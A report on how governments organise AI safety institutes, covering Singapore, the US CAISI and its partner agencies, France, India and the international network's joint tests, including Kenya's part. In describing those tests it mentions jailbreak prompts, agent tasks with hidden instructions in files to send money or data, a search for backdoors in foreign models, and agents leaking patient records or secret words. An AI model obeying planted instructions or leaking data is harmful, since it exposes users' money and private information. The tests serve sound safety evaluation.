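A government that designates an existing centre gets laboratories, a payroll and a research community on the first day. The Centre for Future Generations noted in September 2024 that Singapore had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses, and concluded that reusing an existing body need not mean a slow start. But a centre staffed by privacy researchers still has to find people who can test agents. In October 2024, five months after the designation, Singapore was among the countries still hiring and setting priorities for their institutes, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

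Hiring should be easier in some ways, because a university can offer researchers what they usually want: students, colleagues in neighbouring fields and the freedom to publish. Publishing also helps a small institute gain standing, since other scientists can judge its work without having to trust its government. Baek and colleagues, for example, printed their scoring questions and described their tools, which let other teams find the mistakes.

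A designated research centre is also cheap. The whole Singapore grant was about US$37 million, or a little over US$7 million a year if it lasts for five years. CSIS put the British institute's budget in 2024 at about US$65 million a year. The two bodies do different work, so these figures can't be used to compare value for money, but many governments could afford a respectable institute at Singapore's level of funding.

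The best argument for a small country to have a safety institute is probably its place in international science. Singapore has no developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic, and it can't force a foreign company to do anything. But it can become the place people go for tests in Malay, Tamil or Thai, or for meetings between Chinese and American scientists. CSIS suggested in 2024 that Singapore, whose institute is a university centre with a modest grant, could take on greater responsibilities in the international network, alongside the United States and Britain.

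### What the centre lacks

A university centre has little to offer a developer in exchange for access to an unreleased model. In June 2026 Singapore was still exploring with Microsoft how to get frontier models for safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. This followed worldwide concern about Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws and had been released by Anthropic only to selected firms. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft was not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but said the company had its own model and offered many others through its cloud service. IMDA, the institute and Microsoft also planned to study how governments and operators of critical infrastructure could get access responsibly. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft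 partnership* reported that they expected to produce a white paper.

The government has responded by negotiating on the institute's behalf. In October 2026 the ministry's top official signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers model evaluation and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reported that Anthropic promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models. An exchange could range from a briefing to a test of an unreleased model, so the agreement's value depends on what Anthropic shares. Still, it shows that a designated centre can benefit from the state's bargaining power if a ministry is willing to negotiate for it.

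Secret information is harder for the centre to obtain. A university publishes research and admits students from many countries, so it is an awkward place to keep intelligence about who is trying to build a weapon. Officials could keep that intelligence and tell the researchers what to test for, but then the people who understand the threat would work in a different organisation from those who design the test. K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, has asked AI companies for "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. If the companies agree, they will probably tell the security agencies first, and the centre may find out later or not at all.

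The centre divides its attention between AI safety and its other duties, which still include working on data sharing and digital identity and helping companies develop products. According to NTU, the centre's partners include Mastercard, which has a joint laboratory with the university on digital trust and cybersecurity. The Centre for Future Generations warned that Singapore's institute had to balance safety against goals such as innovation and AI adoption. This tension has grown with the state's interests in AI companies. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million to the country's AI industry, according to IMDA's *Singapore Deepens AI Ecosystem with Global Collaborators to Accelerate Real-World Deployment* (2026). None of this shows that anyone has weakened a test, but a critical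 report on either company would now be inconvenient for more of the government than in 2024.

Singapore's government clearly believes that safety and adoption support each other, because businesses won't use agents they can't trust. This is largely true for leaks of customer data, but less convincing for dangers that fall mainly on people other than the customer. For example, a bank that buys a reliable chatbot has no particular reason to care whether the model behind it could also help someone make a pathogen.

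If the five-year pledge applies to the grant, the money runs out at the end of September 2027. Researchers whose contracts depend on a renewal start looking for other jobs well before then, so the institute may lose some of them if the government waits until the final months to renew. Singapore can certainly afford to continue the funding. It has set aside S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030, according to JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*. However, that budget is for AI research in general, and a safety institute that has to compete for it may drift towards the work funders prefer.

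### South Korea and Canada

South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research organisation, according to CSIS. As in Singapore, the researchers work outside a ministry, in an organisation that already has laboratories. But the South Korean host's main business is research, whereas Singapore's host is a university that also runs degree courses. South Korea also created a new institute within its host, while Singapore gave an existing centre a second title, so the South Korean institute has a clearer identity. In the contributor list of the 2026 Consensus, its staff appear under the institute's name, while the Singaporeans appear under IMDA, a ministry or their universities. The two institutes worked as equals in the study of leaks, so the difference in housing doesn't seem to have mattered much to the science. South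 Korea did its half with Inspect, the British institute's software, and Singapore built its own software.

Canada's arrangement is nearly the reverse of Singapore's, in which a university centre gets its policy and diplomacy from a government agency. The Canadian institute, founded in November 2024, belongs to the federal industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. It has C$50 million over five years and gets part of its science from a research programme run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

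The difference would matter most if the money ran short. Canada could end or shrink the CIFAR programme and still have officials whose job is AI safety. If Singapore let its grant lapse, IMDA would still have AI Verify and its foreign contacts, but it would have to find another institution to do much of the research. The disadvantage of Canada's arrangement is the extra step between the officials who want an answer and the academics who might provide it. Singapore has that step too, although IMDA's part in the technical work probably makes it shorter.

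## Work spread across agencies: the United States

When the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, several departments already employed specialists in nuclear, biological and cyber threats. The government left them there and put the institute in NIST, which doesn't regulate AI companies and which many of them were used to working with. As a result, three years and two name changes later, the institute still has to rely on other departments for much of its knowledge of weapons and persuade developers to show it their models.

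### Three names

The Commerce Department originally wanted the institute to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers somewhere to study new risks. The institute announced its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Three months later it founded the international network and set up the TRAINS Taskforce.

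Donald Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department complained in its announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

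Under the new mandate, NIST wants the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, which leaves less room for research on dangers that nobody has yet seen. The centre's duties no longer include authenticating AI-generated content, but it gained a good deal of work on foreign systems. It looks for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' models and studies how widely people are adopting foreign systems. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan added that the centre should lead assessments of AI's risks to national security.

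Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the centre's core function in 2026 as largely unchanged. The centre stayed in NIST, still relied on voluntary agreements, and kept working with the British institute. It has assessed several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and published the results. This work fits the new priorities. It is also practical, because open-weight models come without confidentiality terms, so the centre can publish its findings much more easily than with an unreleased American model.

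The centre's reasons for working with other countries have changed more than the work itself. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It was discussing practices for running automated tests well, which would also have suited the old institute.

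The second change of name, in autumn 2026, seems to have altered only the vocabulary. Trump had started to call AI "super intelligence" in September, and by the 30th NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence*. Apart from the new term, the duties of the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are nearly word for word those of June 2025. Since the change of name, the centre has published the draft on uplift and practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test models, both of which would have fitted the earlier mandate. The new term could still confuse foreign partners, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, and the centre now uses it for ordinary commercial models.

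Neither change needed a vote in Congress. The centre still had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and bills to change that had not passed. A commerce secretary can therefore rewrite the centre's mandate about as easily as a British minister can redirect the AI Security Institute, even though the centre reports to the secretary through NIST.

### The parts of the arrangement

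The centre depends on people and organisations with very different reasons to help it.

| Part | What it contributes | Whether it must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| The centre | Agreements with developers, unclassified tests and one contact point for industry | Yes, it answers to the commerce secretary |
| The rest of NIST | Measurement science, guidelines and links to standards bodies | Largely, because it has the same leadership |
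| TRAINS Taskforce | Specialists who join tests and comment on them | No, their own agencies decide how much they do |
| Defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Secure facilities, secret information and knowledge of weapons | Only if the president or their own leaders tell them to |
| NIST consortium | Methods and comments from companies, universities and non-profits | No, members volunteer |
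| Developers | Unreleased models and technical help | No, the agreements are voluntary |

A single contact point helps a company because several agencies may want to see the same model. Without the centre, a developer might have to negotiate separately with the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that breaks and protects codes. Each would have its own questions and its own terms for protecting secrets. The centre can negotiate once and bring in the other agencies. But an agency with its own contacts at OpenAI or Google can bypass the centre, and a company may prefer to deal directly with whichever agency worries it most.

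NIST has experience in interpreting measurements. Its guide on the statistics of AI evaluations, for example, recommends that testers state which statistical model they use to analyse results. Another NIST document covers the difficulties of monitoring AI systems once they are in use. The centre also shares work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which has long written guidance on computer security. NIST planned a workshop on AI incidents to inform future guidelines from both the centre and the laboratory. Companies don't have to follow these guidelines, though a buyer or a court may eventually treat them as good practice.

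The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce is the main way for specialists elsewhere in government to take part in tests. Its first members, in November 2024, came from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. A chemist who has worked on nerve agents can judge whether a model's instructions would work, while a machine-learning researcher may see only that they look plausible. But NIST says only that such evaluators "may participate" in tests, which does not oblige their agencies to release them.

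Some tests must be run outside the centre. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone writes it down, so a realistic test of whether a model could help design one needs people with clearances and secure computers, which the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies have. The centre can help plan such a test and supply its methods, but it can't order the test or publish much about it.

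The NIST consortium is the widest and loosest part of the arrangement. NIST launched it in early 2024 to bring in outside organisations, and it had more than 280 members by that December, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page. Its focus is now "AI innovation and adoption", and NIST has given it six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Members can tell NIST that a draft method won't work in a hospital or a small company, a problem that frontier-model testers might miss. The consortium is much less useful for finding out what an unreleased model can do, because its members include competitors.

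The centre also makes agreements with individual organisations for specific needs. In March 2026 it started work with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). If such methods work, a company and a government could test a model together without either revealing its secrets. The centre signed another agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. This gives the centre's testing methods a use even when developers ignore the results.

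### A model's path through the agencies

The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover joint research as well as testing. NIST expects them to support "voluntary product improvements" and help officials understand better how American AI compares with that of other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. By Tom's Hardware's count, all five major American frontier developers then had agreements.

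Under these terms, the centre's own staff would run the first, unclassified tests of a new Google model. If those raised a question about hacking or biology, the centre could ask members of the TRAINS Taskforce to design further tasks or judge the model's answers. A question that depended on secret information would move to a classified setting. Google would then receive the findings, but in May NIST announced no minimum testing period and no requirement that companies wait for the results. NIST also didn't say which terms OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated.

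Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed its web page about the agreements. Reuters found on 11 May that the link led to an error message and later to the centre's home page, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department gave no reason. The opening paragraphs of the announcement survive in a bulletin that NIST had emailed to subscribers. Two people familiar with the centre's role said that summer that testing was continuing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Still, removing the page was an odd way to treat the industry's contact point, and a company considering an agreement might reasonably wonder whether the department still stood behind it.

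The testing and release of Anthropic's Mythos were much less orderly. The centre appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline in 2026, when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Chris Fall, the centre's director, received a briefing on what Mythos could do and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials. In late June Lutnick restored access to Mythos for companies and agencies, after he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

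The centre therefore roughly fulfilled its role in the arrangement by testing the model and explaining it to officials, though in Transformer's view its findings had little influence. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, also had the power to block Mythos. But Commerce administers export controls through a different bureau from NIST, under its own senior official, so having both in one department didn't connect the tests to the decision.

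### The federal framework for testing before release

The government has since built a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Trump signed the executive order behind it on 2 June 2026, after models such as Mythos proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

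A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using secret tests of the model's hacking abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together. Early access lets the partners, for example, find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

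The framework selects models only by their cyber ability. It wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at planning how to produce a pathogen. The centre's own agreements still seem to be the main way to test for dangers of that kind before release, which is a good reason to keep them alongside the new framework.

The centre has only a small formal role in the framework, and the order doesn't name it. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, lead the design. They must consult the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. This requirement was added late. A May draft didn't include it and allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also lists several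 officials for the NSA's director to consult when deciding whether a model is covered, but not the commerce secretary.

In practice the centre may do more. In July, Transformer noted reports that it would play a "crucial" role in voluntary standards for models. The centre's staff know the developers and have run many tests, so the NSA has good reason to use them, but outsiders can't check how much it does. The White House announced that the framework was final on 3 August without disclosing the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By early November the administration had refused to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a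 non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence for AI models. However, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may be nearly mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The Mythos case makes this more convincing, since Anthropic had to wait for Lutnick before some of its customers could use a model, even though Trump signed the order that same month. A developer that remembers this will probably share its next model early.

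### The case for a small hub

The best argument for spreading the work across agencies is that a new institute couldn't easily reproduce what the older ones know. Nuclear laboratories have spent decades learning which steps in building a weapon are hard, and intelligence agencies know who is trying to build one. Even with a generous budget, an AI institute would have trouble hiring these agencies' experts, and if it succeeded it would weaken the agencies they left. A hub can ask for a few weeks of their time when a question about a model calls for their expertise.

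Borrowing also prevents duplication. The centre doesn't need its own nuclear laboratory or a secure facility for every kind of test, so it can spend its money on AI researchers, whom the other agencies find hard to recruit. With about $15 million in funding for the year, it could hardly work any other way. The other agencies, in turn, don't each need a large team to negotiate with developers and keep up with new models.

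Agency staff who help with a test may also have to act on the results. If a test shows that a model can break into a water company's control systems, CISA can warn the operators, and its staff will understand the warning better if they helped design the test.

The executive order could be read as support for this division of labour. The NSA understands offensive hacking better than NIST does, so it makes sense for the NSA to set the threshold for dangerous cyber abilities. The centre can then study the wider range of risks, develop methods that outsiders may read, and deal with companies on unclassified matters. On this reading, the centre's small part in the framework reflects each agency doing what it does best.

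### A hub that depends on goodwill

That reading assumes the agencies want to work through the hub, and they don't have to. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to the centre. Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel anyone either, yet Transformer thinks it has more influence in its own government, so a lack of legal power can't fully explain the American centre's weaker influence. But the British institute employs most of the people it needs for a test, while the American centre needs goodwill from developers to get a model and then from other agencies to test it fully.

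Agencies are least likely to lend staff out of goodwill when the work is most urgent. A model that finds thousands of software flaws will keep the NSA and CISA busy with their own networks, so they may have few people to lend when the centre wants them. The specialists' managers will also judge them mainly on their work for their own agencies. A hub can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how many days of staff time each agency will provide, and by paying for them, but the May announcement mentioned no such commitment from the agencies on the TRAINS Taskforce.

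Duplication can also return. The centre already tests models for cyber risks, and the order now requires other agencies to maintain a secret set of cyber tests. Some overlap is useful because two teams may find different weaknesses, but it becomes wasteful if a developer has to prepare the same model twice or if the teams can't compare results because one set of tests is secret. The NSA and the centre could avoid most of this waste by sharing tasks and scoring methods, but the public can't tell whether they do.

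The centre's role as industry's main contact is also less secure than its mandate suggests. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the government's personnel office, but not from Commerce. A few days earlier, companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House had agreed to work with independent auditors. A developer could now discuss the safety of one model with the centre, the NSA, the new force and an auditor, which is close to what a single contact point was supposed to prevent.

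The force might help the centre if it told other agencies to share people and findings. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which could at least bring test results closer to decisions. But the centre's authority under such an arrangement comes from the White House, which can withdraw it at any time. When Lutnick changed the name in 2025, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that lawmakers still had to give the centre enough resources and authority. The events of 2026 have mostly strengthened his point about authority. A short law requiring named agencies to answer the centre's requests for help within a set time would fix more of the problem than another change of name.

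### France and India

France also spreads the work across existing bodies, but coordinates it from a stronger position. The government announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in late January 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, steers it with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory and a government unit that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. The government created no new legal body, so the scientists stay with their existing employers.

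Unlike NIST, the French secretariat already coordinates security policy between ministries, so it should find it easier to settle a dispute over who tests what, or to pass a secret warning to the right office. But INESIA's evaluations may follow the state's security concerns more than the interests of INESIA's scientists. INESIA is also tasked with regulatory support, because France has to apply the European Union's AI law, while the American centre is supposed to resist burdensome foreign rules.

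INESIA is operating, at least as a research partner. France belongs to the international network and has taken part in its joint tests of AI agents, and INESIA's work with Singapore's institute shows that it can make commitments abroad. This suggests a functioning group of experts, but it is weaker evidence that INESIA can test a frontier developer's unreleased model in depth. INESIA didn't need to build a large central team before starting because its members have their own laboratories and staff.

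India announced its AI Safety Institute in the same month as France, with a "hub-and-spoke" design. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the electronics and information technology ministry's programme for developing AI, and the spokes are universities and other research organisations. The spokes mainly provide academic research, whereas the American centre relies on other agencies for classified information and weapons expertise. India's arrangement suits a country that wants to test AI in its many languages and public services. It would be less useful for questions about nuclear weapons, unless the ministry also brought in India's security agencies.

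India's arrangement has so far worked more through research projects than through a central testing team. The mission's early projects on safe and trusted AI covered subjects such as reducing bias, making models forget data, and auditing algorithms. A university can do this work well without access to unreleased models. India was also not among the ten members of the international network that NIST listed in February 2026, the month India hosted a global AI summit. The ministry can steer the spokes through grants, which gives it more influence over them than the American centre has over the NSA. But grants fund research projects, and a government that needs an answer about a new model within two weeks will need staff it can call on.

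## Participation in the international network by small states

A government with no testing team can still take part in tests of advanced AI models by joining the international network of institutes. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most are rich, but Kenya is a lower-middle-income country and the only African member, so it is the best case for judging what membership offers a small state. Here, a small state is one with little public capacity to test such models, whatever its population.

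### How the network works

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Kenya didn't sign, but it was a member by that November, when the US institute founded the network and hosted the first meeting in San Francisco.

Membership in the network seems to require little. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that members promised to share, "as appropriate", research findings, results of their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools. This wording lets each member decide what to share. Members can also stay out of joint work, as the United States did with the third joint test while remaining a member.

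The promises did not cover unreleased models, computing power or money. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The network's other eight members had to wait for the British institute's findings, released six days after the announcement.

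In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflected "evolving priorities". Britain became the network's coordinator. A small state can gain from the emphasis on measurement, because methods of measurement are among the easiest things to share. But a group focused on measurement has less reason to discuss what its members should do about a dangerous model, and a state without testers needs the most help with that.

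### Three joint tests

The network had published three joint tests by October 2026. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to work out what each member did.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore with Japan; United Kingdom for cybersecurity | Singapore for leaks and fraud; United Kingdom for cybersecurity |
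| Models in the language work | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight |
| Languages | 14 in one of the benchmarks | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | Three existing benchmarks | Harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards; cyber tests | Jobs for agents with simulated tools; cyber tests |
| Kenya's recorded part | None | Marking and analysing answers in Kiswahili | Ten new fraud tasks, translation, marking and analysis |

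In the pilot, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The three leads did the testing. Other members gave "input", but the leads didn't record who contributed what. Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing the two African languages.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, invasions of privacy or breaches of intellectual property. Others tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on its Moonshot software, while Japan and Australia ran further tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Another AI model and people at the institutes both judged whether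 each answer was acceptable, and the human judgement counted where they disagreed.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English. Both models were weakest on jailbreaking, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them gave acceptable answers to only about half of those prompts. On privacy, though, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. The results come from a single run in each language, so small differences mean little.

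*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, in which members tested models' actions rather than their answers to questions. In the strand on leaks and fraud, two models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools for jobs such as reading files. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake identity. Other tasks were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send someone money or private data. The rest were innocent tasks that an agent could easily carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

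The closed model passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the open model about 23%. The scores are low partly because agents often failed harmless tasks when they couldn't use a tool, and these failures got the same mark as leaking a password. Seah and colleagues treat the scores as less important than what members learned about method, and the clearest lesson was about automatic judges. AI judges disagreed with human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the judge, and were usually more lenient. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

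In all three exercises, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia also ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, before it had set up its present institute. France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some of the tests in the third exercise. Only Canada and Kenya have no record of running a model in any of the three.

### What the members have agreed

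After the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they design a test, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Evaluators should also decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it will perform in ordinary use, because the two require different set-ups. Even a team with little money should check its results, for example by reading records of what the model did. Reports should describe each evaluation separately, give the uncertainty in the results and put the main findings in terms policymakers can follow. Tests should also consider different languages and cultures.

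The members left five questions open: what to test first when money and time are short, which information to withhold, how flexible a standard report template should be, how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it, and whether every test needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm.

The network's members had finished their first guidance document by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a research conference. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping good logs, and is also meant for evaluators outside government. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had also published answers to some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole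 systems. Canada's argued for openness about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold details such as datasets on weapons or hacking.

The French institute, INESIA, wrote about testing with limited resources, which small states usually have to do. It advises evaluators to first ask what decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then run light tests and go deeper only if those find something. A health ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot gives safe advice in the local language could follow this approach with a few nurses and a few hundred questions, without testing whether the model can hack into a power grid.

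The eight points are useful to a new team, which can adopt a tested checklist instead of spending its first year writing one, though a competent researcher would accept most of them without a meeting. The members publish all this material, so a government outside the network can use it too, and any benefit of membership must come from something else.

### What Kenya gave and what it got

Kenya AISI represents Kenya in the network. According to Adan and colleagues, it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate but, as far as public records show, no computing power of its own. They estimate that four Kenyan staff were credited as authors on each of the two 2025 reports, compared with 12 from Singapore. The contributor lists suggest that the same four people were credited both times.

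In the second test, the Kenyan team marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. The two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, a much larger gap than in most languages. The team also found failures that a score alone would not show. Models sometimes promised not to reveal a secret word and then revealed it, or answered Kiswahili questions in English. The AI judge recorded one answer as not being a refusal, even though it began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

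Kenya did more in the third test. Its staff wrote ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the tools the agents would need. These made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks, so the other members' results depended partly on them. Apart from the leads, France was the only other member to contribute new tasks. Kenyan staff also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped to analyse the cyber tests.

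The closed model passed 51% of the Kiswahili tasks, slightly above its average for all languages, and the open model passed 20%, slightly below its own average. These results don't support a simple claim that agents are less safe in Kiswahili. The closed model shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented, and the open model switched to English in about a quarter of its outputs.

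The AI judges disagreed with the Kenyan markers on about 40% of tasks. In the earlier second test, Kiswahili was not among the six languages where the judge and the markers disagreed more than 5% of the time. The two tests used different tasks and judges, so the size of the change means little. But a foreign institute that had seen the earlier result might reasonably have trusted an automatic judge in Kiswahili, and would then have misjudged many of the agent tasks.

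In return, Kenya received credit on two international reports, a named section in each and practice in designing tests for agents. It doesn't seem to have gained the means to repeat those tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the marking guides and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues classify both exercises as "extractive collaboration", in which a partner supplies work or data to a project that others control. They rate Kenya's independence as nonexistent in the second exercise and minimal in the third.

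That judgement seems somewhat harsh. Canada is a rich country with its own institute, and its recorded role was much like Kenya's, so running no models may have been a choice. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that reports may leave out what the smaller partners did. Their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test, so a member that lets others run the tests will score badly however much it shapes the content.

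Kenya may also have more freedom than the records suggest. The datasets for the second test are in Moonshot's public repository and both models were open-weight, so Kenya could repeat the language tests without asking Singapore or a developer, if it had the staff and rented the computers. Repeating the tests and publishing the result would be better evidence of independence than another credit on a joint report.

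### Small states without their own seat

France is the only EU country with its own seat in the network. The other 26 take part through the European Commission's AI Office, which contributed little more than comments to the second joint test but ran cyber evaluations in the third. A small EU country can therefore call on testers without paying for a national institute. The AI Office also enforces a law that applies to developers, an advantage Kenya lacks.

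EU countries share a seat through the Commission, but the Commission chooses what to work on, and a small country's concerns have to compete with those of 26 others. French was the only official EU language besides English in the 2025 language tests, so the tests don't show whether a model's safeguards work in Estonian or Maltese. In language coverage, Kenya has gained more from having its own seat than most EU countries have from sharing one.

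Uganda is outside the network but can still use some of the network's results. Swahili is an official language of Uganda, so Kenya's findings apply there at least in part. Uganda also has its own evaluators, such as Sunbird AI, which studied how much recorded speech a system needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. Sunbird AI designed the study, ran the models and published the results. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end processors.

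South Africa isn't a member either. A team from two of its universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages and tested how well models recognise the feelings in them. The team used university computers and some paid cloud services, with no dedicated funding. Adan and colleagues rate both this team and Sunbird as highly independent, well above Kenya's institute in the joint tests.

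The comparison isn't entirely fair to Kenya, since recognising speech or sentiment is very different from testing whether an agent will commit fraud. A government would learn little from either project about the most dangerous abilities of new models. But the two projects show that a team can evaluate AI in African languages without a large laboratory. A government with such a team nearby could fund it to work on safety, whether or not the country is a member of the network.

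### What a seat is worth

A small state can join the network at little expense because it can contribute what it already has. Kenya has Kiswahili speakers who know how local fraud works, and it took part in two international tests with about four named staff and no recorded computing power. A national team able to run such tests alone would cost much more. Membership also gives those staff regular contact with experienced testers, who can explain why a test failed better than a guidance document can.

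The larger members also need this help. Vij and colleagues warn that translating a prompt literally isn't enough. The Canadian team found that a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to catch copyright abuse, didn't work in Canada because the poem is already out of copyright there. A British or Singaporean tester could easily miss a similar mistake in a Kiswahili prompt about mobile money. Developers also benefit, since they rarely have much evidence about how well their safeguards work in languages like Kiswahili.

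A seat in the network gives a small state some influence over what counts as good testing, while a country that waits for others to finish a standard can usually only comment on it. The members' point about languages and cultures is probably one result of the joint tests, although nobody has published an account of who argued for it. Kenya's fraud tasks are firmer evidence of influence, because they changed what every participant in that strand tested.

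That influence may shrink if governments take the important decisions elsewhere. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and the British institute is preparing new standards for the group. Kenya and Singapore are the only members of the network without their own place in the G20, though Kenya is represented indirectly through the African Union. Kenya will have a say in the technical parts if the network drafts them, but not if the British institute drafts them alone.

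### What the larger members can share

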